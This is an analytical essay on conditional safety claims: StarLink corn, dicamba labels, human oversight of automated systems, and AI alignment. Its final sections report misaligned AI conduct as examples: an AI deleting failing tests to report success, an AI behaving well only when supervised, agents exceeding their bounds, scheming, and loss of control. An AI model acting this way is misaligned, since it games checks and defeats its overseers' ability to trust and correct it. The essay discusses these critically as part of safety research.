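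The developer, Plant Genetic Systems, first sought approval for all uses. About two months later, in November 1997, it asked for temporary approval covering only animal feed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *StarLink™ Corn Controversy*. *The StarLink Situation* (2000) describes a "gold rush" among biotechnology companies, in which getting to market early mattered more than getting full approval.

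The original question was whether Cry9C was an allergen, which scientists could in principle answer by studying the protein. Under the feed-only approval, safety depended instead on whether everyone who grew, stored or sold the corn would keep it out of food.

The EPA (1998) registered StarLink corn in May 1998 only for animal feed, industrial uses such as ethanol, and growing more seed. Corn pollen travels on the wind, so the agency put the same limits on any corn grown within 660 feet of it, including the crops of neighbours who had never bought StarLink. It capped planting at 120,000 acres and made the company liable for its customers' compliance.

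Farmers planted about 9,000 acres that year. The EPA (1999) then raised the cap to 2.5 million acres and required AgrEvo, which by then held the registration, to carry out its own plan for directing the grain to permitted uses. One small harvest was very little evidence that such a plan would work at that scale.

### Keeping the grain apart

American farmers typically haul their corn to a local grain elevator, which mixes it with other farmers' corn and sells it to feedlots, ethanol plants and food mills. StarLink kernels look like any others. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, a policy research project, reported that many observers criticized StarLink's approval because the grain trade had no established system for keeping particular lots of corn separate.

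Even good compliance would not have met the condition that no StarLink get into food. In 2000 farmers planted StarLink on about 350,000 acres, less than half a percent of the country's corn. Suppose, with invented figures from here on, that one truckload in 200 is StarLink and that growers send 95% of it to the right buyers. The other 5% goes to ordinary elevators, where it makes up one truckload in 4,000. If a bin holds 200 truckloads, about one bin in twenty contains some StarLink, and a food mill that buys the contents of 50 bins has a better than 90% chance of receiving some. The growers' efforts have still cut the amount of StarLink in food by a factor of twenty, which would matter a great deal if the protein were dangerous only in large amounts.

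In September 2000 an environmental group found StarLink in food, and manufacturers recalled taco shells, tortillas and many other products. Because handlers mix corn thoroughly, nobody could establish how much StarLink had entered the food supply, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Aventis, which had taken over StarLink's registration, gave it up.

The losses fell on farmers, food companies and grain exporters as well as Aventis, and Discover's *Genetically Altered Corn* reported that the total might exceed $1 billion. StarLink had earned less than $1 million, according to *Anti-borer corn seed still has a few bugs*. The liability clause had some effect, since Aventis paid farmers a premium to buy back contaminated corn. But it only determined who would pay afterwards, and could not help elevator operators identify which loads contained StarLink.

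### Whether StarLink made anyone ill

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked CDC to investigate reports from people who believed the corn had made them ill. CDC's *Executive Summary* counts 28 people who had apparent allergic reactions and had eaten corn products that may have contained StarLink. Seventeen gave blood, and CDC's *Research Protocol* describes how the laboratory tested it for IgE antibodies against Cry9C. IgE is the type of antibody that causes immediate allergic reactions. The results gave no evidence that the protein had caused the reactions. CDC added in its *Summary and Recommendations* that it could not completely rule this out, partly because some food allergies occur without detectable IgE in the blood.

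Environmental Defense, an advocacy group, objected that the study covered a few people who had come forward and missed those most at risk, such as young children and food workers heavily exposed to corn. In July 2001 a panel of government scientific advisers said nobody had proved StarLink safe as food, according to an Associated Press story reposted in GMWatch's *EPA rejects biotech corn as human food*. The panel wanted a wider search for cases.

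These are fair criticisms of a small study. Still, millions of people had probably eaten some StarLink by then, and investigators had not confirmed any allergic reactions to it. It probably did little or no harm to health. That doesn't vindicate the approval, because EPA had been unable to establish in 1998 that the protein was harmless, and the condition it chose to protect the public failed almost at once.

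The condition was also incomplete. *StarLink Corn A Risk Analysis* (2002) called for regulators to consider allergens in the air that workers and nearby communities breathe. A rule that kept the corn out of food would not have protected feed mill workers from inhaling those allergens.

In a statement carried by Just Food, the food industry called the risk extremely low and blamed EPA's policy of approving crops for feed and food separately. That was a reasonable complaint from taco makers, though the seed company had asked for the separate approval. EPA accepted the point and said it would no longer approve crops like corn for feed unless it also approved them for food, so a developer now has to satisfy the agency about the crop itself. StarLink almost disappeared. In 2006, more than 99.99% of over 412 million bushels tested negative, and EPA concluded that further testing by grain handlers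 and millers would not protect anyone, according to SeedQuest (2007).

### Dicamba's changing label

The harm dicamba can do has never been in much doubt. It kills broadleaf plants by mimicking a growth hormone, and American farmers have used it since the 1960s. Wind can carry droplets away during spraying, and in warm weather the chemical can evaporate from leaves hours or days later and drift a mile or more. Farmers therefore mostly used it before planting, or early in the season on crops that naturally tolerate it, such as corn and wheat.

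By the early 2000s many weeds had become resistant to glyphosate, the main ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup. The company responded by engineering soybeans and cotton to tolerate another herbicide, dicamba, so that farmers could spray it over the growing crop in summer. Monsanto and two competitors also made versions of dicamba that evaporated less. In 2016 the EPA approved these versions for two years, writing that the new formulas and the label restrictions should "eliminate any offsite exposures". Anyone who uses a pesticide is legally required to follow its label.

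*National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling, recounts the first two seasons in detail. The EPA (2021) and the Office of Indiana State Chemist (2022), which regulates pesticides in Indiana, describe later seasons.

| Label issued | Main restrictions added | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | No spraying in wind above 15 mph, during temperature inversions (when cool air is trapped near the ground) or within 24 hours of expected rain; 110-foot downwind buffer | 2017: 2,708 complaints under investigation; an estimated 3.6 million acres of soybeans damaged |
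| 2017 | Wind between 3 and 10 mph; daylight only; special training | 2018: about 1.1 million acres damaged by mid-July in 18 states |
| 2018 | No spraying near sunrise or sunset; last spraying 45 days after planting for soybeans, 60 for cotton | 2019: no significant improvement in most states |
| 2020 | 240-foot downwind buffer; an additive to reduce evaporation; last spraying on 30 June for soybeans, 30 July for cotton | 2021: about 3,500 reports; more than 1 million acres of soybeans allegedly damaged |

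The damaged soybeans did not have the tolerance gene. EPA thinks the 2021 count is far too low, because it had estimated a year earlier that only one in 25 incidents was reported to it. If that ratio still held in 2021, there were nearly 90,000 incidents that year.

Some states went further than the federal label. In 2018 Minnesota banned over-the-top spraying after 20 June and on days above 85°F, and complaints there fell from 250 to 29. Illinois added no restrictions, and complaints rose from 245 to 330. Weather and farmers' willingness to complain may explain part of the difference, but they probably don't explain all of a drop of almost 90%. Minnesota's rules were also simple to follow, because a farmer could look up the date and the temperature, whereas the federal label required judgments about wind, inversions and neighbouring crops.

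### Whether anyone could follow the label

In June 2020 the Ninth Circuit struck down the 2018 approval. It found that EPA had understated the damage and entirely ignored the likelihood that farmers would not comply. The restrictions on earlier labels had been "difficult if not impossible" for even conscientious users to follow, and the 2018 restrictions were stricter.

Two Purdue University specialists calculated that the rules and the weather left only 47 hours of legal spraying time near one Indiana research station in June 2018. Only two days had at least eight such hours. A Kentucky farmer described a field he could never legally spray because it was surrounded by sensitive crops, and the label required a wind of at least 3 mph but forbade spraying when the wind blew towards a sensitive crop. He added that some local farmers viewed fines as a cost of doing business.

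The best evidence on the other side is a survey the Illinois Fertilizer and Chemical Association made of its members that summer. About 66% said their operators could follow the label effectively, 28% said they could most of the time, and 6% said they could not. These were commercial applicators judging their own work, so the true figure may be lower. Even excellent compliance can still allow a lot of damage when so many people are spraying. Farmers planted 56 million acres with dicamba-tolerant seed in 2018. If they had sprayed every acre once and followed the label on 95% of them (an invented figure), they would still have broken it on 2.8 million acres.

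Monsanto argued that most of the damage had other causes. It evaluated 450 of the calls it received in 2018 and reported only eight incidents in which evaporation of its product was a possible explanation. Many of the affected fields were near corn, where farmers might have used older kinds of dicamba. The company also suggested that publicity had led people to report damage they had previously overlooked. The court was unpersuaded, because farmers had sprayed dicamba on corn for decades with few complaints, and that use had been declining, so it could hardly explain a surge in 2017.

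Monsanto was right that dicamba is not the only herbicide that drifts. EPA's *Dicamba 2021 Report on Dicamba Incidents* cites a survey in which 45% of midwestern specialty crop growers had some drift damage in 2020. The survey did not distinguish dicamba from 2,4-D or glyphosate. Some reports must therefore be wrong about the cause, but such errors don't account for the overall rise. Only 6% of growers in the same survey reported damage when they detected it.

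The approvals also burdened people who had never used dicamba. Many soybean farmers told seed dealers they would buy tolerant seed only to protect their crops from their neighbours' dicamba. Peach growers and gardeners did not have that option, because there were no tolerant peaches or tomatoes to buy. The court found that EPA had ignored both this pressure on farmers and the bitterness dicamba had caused in farming communities. In 2016, an argument over drift in Arkansas ended in a fatal shooting.

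### The 2020 approval and the 2024 ruling

EPA approved dicamba again four months after losing in court, this time for five years. It was 90% confident that the new measures would prevent any movement off the field, so it treated the effect on neighbours as minimal. But the neighbours' losses would come almost entirely in the other 10%, if the measures failed, so the agency had repeated the nuclear regulator's mistake with waste.

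In *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona called this reasoning "circular". EPA had reasoned that there was no risk if the measures worked, and so saw no need to estimate the cost of that risk. But the court cancelled the approval for a different reason, which was that EPA had skipped the required public notice and comment. It thought comments from people with damaged crops would probably have changed the outcome.

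The evidence before the Arizona court also suggested that following the label might not prevent damage. Some states told EPA that applicators were obeying the 2020 label and dicamba was still leaving the fields, because the required additive did not reduce evaporation enough. Others blamed applicators who struggled with the restrictions or ignored them. They could both be right about different places. But if the first group was right, "safe provided users follow the label" was false, because neighbours' crops would have been damaged even with perfect compliance.

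### What growers would lose

Both courts accepted that dicamba has benefits. Palmer amaranth, a weed that survives glyphosate, can grow three inches a day and take over a field. The manufacturers' experts told the Arizona court that herbicide-resistant weeds cost American agriculture more than $2 billion. Without dicamba, farmers can switch to crops that tolerate 2,4-D. But before the 2022 season, Feedstuffs' *Further EPA dicamba restrictions could be coming* warned that there might not be enough of the seed or the herbicide at short notice, and that farmers who could not get them might lose yield. 2,4-D can also drift, so switching would not entirely solve the problem for neighbours.

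However, EPA declined in 2018 to find that dicamba protected yields better than other weed control programmes. Weeds are also becoming resistant to dicamba, which reduces its benefit over time.

Some farmers have found a way to comply that does not depend on the wind. Kevin Johnson, who grows corn and soybeans in eastern Illinois, told Michigan Public (*A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees*, 2026) that his family and their neighbours coordinate which herbicide-tolerant soybeans they plant, so that spraying on one farm does not harm the crop next door. Johnson thinks careless users threaten the product for everyone else. Such coordination can work well among a few families who know each other, but it is much harder to extend to an orchard or an oak wood a mile away.

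### The 2026 approval

No over-the-top dicamba product was registered for the 2024 and 2025 seasons. EPA proposed a new approval in July 2025 and issued it on 6 February 2026, two years to the day after the Arizona ruling, as DTN's *EPA Green Lights OTT Dicamba Again* (2026) notes. EPA's *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops* calls the restrictions the strongest in the agency's history. The main changes are:

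- Farmers may not spray when the forecast is 95°F or higher. Between 85°F and 95°F they may spray only half of their untreated acres, and must wait two days before treating the rest.
- They must use twice as much of the additive that reduces evaporation.
- They may use at most one pound of dicamba per acre a year, down from two.
- They must take measures against runoff, such as planting cover crops or buffer strips.

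Halving the limit changes less than it seems to, because the 2020 label already allowed only two over-the-top sprayings a year, as Oklahoma Farm Report notes. EPA also dropped the calendar cut-offs. It had once estimated that the 30 June cut-off for soybeans could have prevented 55% of reported incidents, but reports hardly changed after it took effect. The temperature limit addresses evaporation more directly than the cut-offs did, but farmers may now spray in July, which is hotter than June, on any day that stays cool enough. Illinois and Indiana have kept their own June cut-offs.

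EPA's finding that dicamba poses no unreasonable risk still depends on people applying it "according to label directions", and those directions are longer than ever. The National Cotton Council welcomed the approval but asked for requirements that are "workable in the field", according to Cotton Grower's *EPA Announces Reapproval of Dicamba Products*. In September 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity's *Documents* (2026) released government records that, according to the Center, show EPA offering Bayer, Monsanto's owner, a choice of stricter and looser restrictions before proposing the rules. The Center is suing over dicamba and is not neutral. It is normal to ask a manufacturer what is practical, but growers, not the manufacturer, lose crops if the restrictions are too loose.

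The new approval is better than the last in one respect, because it gives EPA a date by which it must review the evidence. EPA had proposed to approve dicamba without an expiry condition, but limited the final approval to the 2026 and 2027 seasons. It has promised to study damage reports and compliance over that time, and to tighten the rules or withdraw the approval if the rules are not working. However, the 2016 approval had a similar provision, and EPA renewed it after two bad seasons.

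If EPA relies on the reports it receives to measure the damage, it may again miss most incidents. In Iowa, an inspector can take a week to visit a damaged field, and by then the herbicide may no longer be detectable. A serious review would need surveys of fields near treated crops, including fields whose owners have not complained.

The groups that won in 2020 and 2024 sued again within weeks of the approval. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, their challenge to the original 2016 approval never produced a ruling because that approval expired first. The current approval expires on 6 February 2028.

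## Automated decisions: safe provided a human is watching

The dicamba approvals depended on whether farmers could follow the label. A similar question arises when a government or company calls an automated system acceptable because a person reviews its output or can override it. People have given this reassurance about software that scores defendants, reads mammograms, writes code and drives cars. One specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". Safety depends on whether the person would catch a serious error, which is harder to show than the person's presence.

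### Article 14 of the AI Act

The main legal text is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. These include AI for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, and AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

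- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

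The drafters clearly understood that a person can be present and still be of no use. But Article 14 of the AI Act only requires developers to make good oversight possible. It does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch, or require anyone to measure it. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for automation bias is divided unevenly between developers and users. A developer can warn about the problem, but the hospital or bank that uses the system decides how many cases each reviewer must handle each day.

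Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to cover most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one standard, on quality management.

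Delaying enforcement until companies can tell how to comply is reasonable, but organizations are using the systems in the meantime. Systems already in use on the start date will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring system that a private company introduces in 2027 may therefore never have to meet Article 14.

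### What the overseer has to do

To correct an error, the overseer has to notice it, have time to look into it, know better than the system on that point, and have the authority to overrule it. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 90% chance of success if the earlier ones succeeded. The overseer would then correct about 66% of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and about a third would get through even though each step usually succeeds.

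Overseers also overturn some outputs that were right. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, the final error rate depends on both habits (all figures invented):

| Errors the overseer corrects | Correct outputs the overseer overturns | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5% |
| 66% | None | 1.7% |
| 66% | 3% | 4.6% |
| 66% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 2% | 5.4% |

In the last two rows, the decisions would be more accurate without an overseer. Because the system is usually right, overturning even a small share of its good outputs can cancel the benefit of catching most of the bad ones. Counting overrides isn't enough to tell whether oversight is working.

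Each step can fail in practice. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could overrule any alert, but they saw one patient at a time, and the poor performance was visible only across thousands of patients.

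In software development, AI tools can write code faster than people can read it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, counted most changes made by people working with AI as closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers there were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had written on code in early 2024. The figure for code with no trace of AI was 46%, so reviewers were commenting less on both kinds of code. The decline is large enough to be a concern, though some of it could reflect cleaner code.

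The hardest step to guarantee is that the human knows better than the system, since organizations often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through six complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently could not tell when to accept its advice, or did not ask for it in a useful way. The gap would be far wider with a superintelligence, which would exceed the best humans in nearly every field.

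### Green's survey of oversight policies

Ben Green described this problem in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), before the AI Act became law. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He concluded that the vast majority of the research he reviewed on how people work with algorithms suggests that they cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies depend on.

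Some overseers trust the machine too much. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Others make decisions worse by overruling it. American judges had full authority to overrule algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial. They often did so, which raised detention rates, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning did not reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong advice more.

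Green found an especially clear conditional reassurance in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to consult a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may, the court needed evidence that judges use it well.

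He also argued that oversight policies can do harm by making officials and the public comfortable with flawed systems. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency should have to justify it in writing and show that the planned oversight works, through experiments first with lay people and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the results. Until an agency had evidence that its oversight worked, he argued, everyone should assume it was ineffective.

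That default may be too strict for some uses. Algorithms can be more accurate and consistent than the officials they assist, so a long approval process leaves people with the errors of the old system. There is also some evidence in favor of human oversight. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the mistakes made by a tool that scores reports of neglect. Green acknowledges this finding and accepts that better design could help, for instance by having people make their own decision before they see the algorithm's. His proposal would let an agency show that its own staff also catch an algorithm's mistakes.

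### Experiments with wrong advice

Sánchez reviews several experiments on how doctors perform when the AI is wrong. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. Even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

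In another experiment, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had AI support. An overseer may stay alert to a strange warning from a machine and still take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

Training is the obvious remedy, and the AI Act requires it, but it was not enough in a randomized trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with optional advice from a language model. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered advice. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much the training helped.

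These studies don't measure how large the effect would be in an ordinary clinic. They were small, no patient's health was at stake, and the AI was wrong much more often than a product in clinical use would be. The weakness also isn't specific to AI. When other researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, it misled them about as much either way. But the experiments do show that a qualified person with full authority to disagree can still miss errors they would have caught alone.

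Oversight may also weaken with time. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists began using AI that points out growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. But if the doctors really were losing skill, a test of their oversight on the first day would overstate how good it would be years later.

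### Supervised driving and the blame for a crash

Supervised driving software steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The car is said to be safe provided the driver pays attention. The driver has full authority to override the software and may well make better decisions than it does, but it is hard to stay attentive with nothing to do, possibly for hours, and the driver may then have only a second or two to react.

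The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

Green, who cites Elish, gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, with the chief saying that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The investigation had been careless, but the department's leaders had chosen to use a system that the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

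A Florida jury divided the blame differently. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator and had overridden the software. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them watching.

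In August 2025 the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

The jury blamed the driver for his inattention but held the carmaker responsible too. Drivers are known to get distracted, and a carmaker can reduce the risk, for example by monitoring their eyes or limiting where the software works. The prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to do so. However, one verdict cannot show whether supervised software causes more crashes than people driving unaided. That would take data on many cars in comparable conditions, measuring how the software and its drivers perform together.

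### The Swedish mammography trial

Swedish researchers ran a test of this kind for breast screening before AI support came into wide use. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to the normal procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and helped them look for cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

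| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%, as Sánchez notes.

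The last row was the trial's main outcome, because it includes cancers that the readers overlooked. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in these cancers. The rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces these cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported the 12% reduction as a finding.

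This result is compatible with the experiments on wrong advice. The Swedish radiologists may well have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them, but it helped them find more than enough others to make up for it. The trial compared this net effect with existing practice. A test of the AI without radiologists could not have measured it, nor could an experiment made up mostly of the AI's errors. Nobody had to estimate how often a radiologist would catch the AI's mistakes, because the trial's figures already reflected any cancers missed as a result.

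The result applies to the one AI system and one national programme that the researchers tested. AI support had a different effect in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, where radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Without AI, they found 307 of the 379 cancers and correctly cleared 255 healthy women. With AI, they found 284 cancers and correctly cleared 326 healthy women. The developers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so the unusual mix of cases may explain much of the difference. The Swedish trial is the better guide for a screening programme. A hospital that installs another AI system, or gives its radiologists less time per image, would need new evidence.

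The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. But the researchers had met the condition for the outcomes they did measure, which is much more than a rule requiring a radiologist to be present would have achieved.

### Doubled output with less human review

A software company provides further evidence that adding AI need not lower quality. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of code changes per developer roughly doubled, and the changes became larger. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones, a rough sign of mistakes, did not rise. Developers also did not have to fix bugs unusually often after adding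 AI-written code.

Over the same period, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, so it would be a mistake to credit human reviewers with keeping quality up. AI review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%. Quality may have held up because of the AI reviewers, or because the AI wrote good code to begin with. If so, "safe provided a human reviews it" was the wrong condition, and the company should be checking how reliable its AI review is.

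The people who still reviewed code did scrutinize it. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval than comparable changes by the same authors, and received slightly more comments. Reversals are a narrow measure, since they miss undiscovered security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

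Mistakes in code are often easy to undo, so light review is more tolerable for code than for a prison sentence or a cancer diagnosis. But a faulty change to a payment system can do a lot of damage before anyone reverses it. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go in without human approval, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

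## Advanced AI: safe provided it is aligned

People who review today's AI already miss many of its mistakes, and they would catch far fewer from a superintelligence. Developers who hope to build one therefore want it to be *aligned*, meaning that it pursues the aims its developers or users intend. They say such an AI could cure diseases and make everyone richer. Nobody yet knows how to make sure a superintelligence is aligned, and the leading plan for finding out is to have AI do the research.

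### What alignment requires

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), divides alignment into two parts. *Goal alignment* is whether an AI tries to accomplish its assigned goal. A coding assistant that deletes failing tests so it can report success lacks goal alignment. *Value alignment* is whether the AI behaves well when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when it faces a new situation. Suppose someone asks an AI to get a website back online, and it comes across a colleague's password. Its instructions may not cover that, so what it does next depends on its values.

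Companies mainly use two methods to train models to be aligned. In one, a second AI scores the model's actions against written principles, and training rewards the actions that conform. This works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. In a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were clearly out of bounds. The other method builds on the good behaviour described in the text a model first learns from. Later training on very hard goals can undo that behaviour, because the model may learn to twist decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

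Checking whether an advanced AI is aligned is harder than testing Roy Curtiss's weakened bacterium, which researchers could feed to rats. The test would have to show how the AI acts when it has real power and nobody is watching, and nobody can safely run that test. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests and staged temptations, and then judge how much the results reveal about how the AI would act in the real situation.

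Judging whether a system is aligned gets harder as systems improve. Reviewers understand less of a more capable system's work, and the system has more ways to misbehave. It also faces situations less like those in its training, where its values may not carry over. It might even behave well only when it believes people are supervising it.

### What laboratory leaders have promised

AI companies' leaders vary in how closely they tie the benefits they promise to the condition that AI is aligned. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected the company's systems to make "small new discoveries" by 2026 and possibly "big ones" by 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. As reported, his only condition was that the plan held. But The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous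 AI researcher by early 2028* reports that Pachocki's part of the same roadmap listed five layers of safety, beginning with value alignment. OpenAI had included the condition, but anyone who heard only Altman's forecast would have missed it.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could bring "extremely rapid and robust economic growth" if it became far better than people at most cognitive tasks. The condition in this prediction concerns ability, not safety. Amodei proposed a separate safety condition for the most powerful models: outside testers would examine them for several dangers, including loss of control, and the government would be able to block any that failed.

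On 6 September 2026 Pachocki wrote that "aligned AI" could advance science, produce new therapies and bring material abundance, but added that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. The same day, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that automated AI research would lead to models that improve human welfare "if it is done responsibly". "Responsibly" is a vaguer condition than "aligned", but OpenAI also admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully runs its own improvement.

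Such promises are almost bound to be true when they include the condition. A very capable AI that does what people want would do a great deal of good, just as a cipher that nobody can break is secure. The main exception is an AI aligned with a user who wants bad things, such as a dictator. Otherwise, nearly all the uncertainty is about whether anyone can align such an AI.

### What would count as a solution

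The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives one of the more careful definitions of a solution in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* People would have to build superintelligent AI agents, become able to use the agents' main abilities safely, and gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence. They would also have to avoid a *loss of control*, in which AIs acting against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet.

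There are other ways not to fail. People could avoid the problem by never building such agents, and might still get many of the benefits from narrower AI. They could also do what Carlsmith calls handling the problem, which means building the agents but using them only for limited tasks, such as mathematics research. He thinks giving up some of the benefits for safety should remain an option.

This definition is weaker than the word "solved" suggests. It doesn't require that the methods work on still more powerful systems, that they cost no more than a reckless competitor's, or that control lasts even a few decades. One laboratory could solve alignment in this sense and the world could still lose control because of another laboratory's AI, so "our system is aligned", even if true, would not establish that advanced AI is safe. Carlsmith accepts the weaker definition because whoever succeeded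 would have safe, superintelligent help with the remaining problems.

There is also no agreed test for whether an AI system is aligned. Curtiss's bacterium had to meet a survival limit set in advance, but no regulator has set a comparable figure for alignment.

### Having AI do the research

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. It formed a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's first aim was to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

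The idea outlasted the team. In October 2025, Altman set two new goals: an AI with the skills of a research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The goals were for AI research in general and included no date for solving alignment. OpenAI says it reached the intern goal on time. It expects the full researcher by March 2028 and hopes this system will also help solve alignment.

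By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using AI agents for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day of human work. The agents still needed a lot of guidance. People set the research priorities and stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out how such a plan would work. They are researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and they drew on earlier proposals by Leike, Carlsmith and others. The plan has three steps:

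1. Build AI agents that can do experimental alignment work, such as writing code and running tests, and confirm that they are not *scheming*, which means secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim.
2. Have these agents work with people to assess whether the next, more capable generation is scheming. If the risk looks low enough, put that generation to work on assessing the one after it.
3. Hand over the main responsibility once the agents are better than people at all the relevant tasks.

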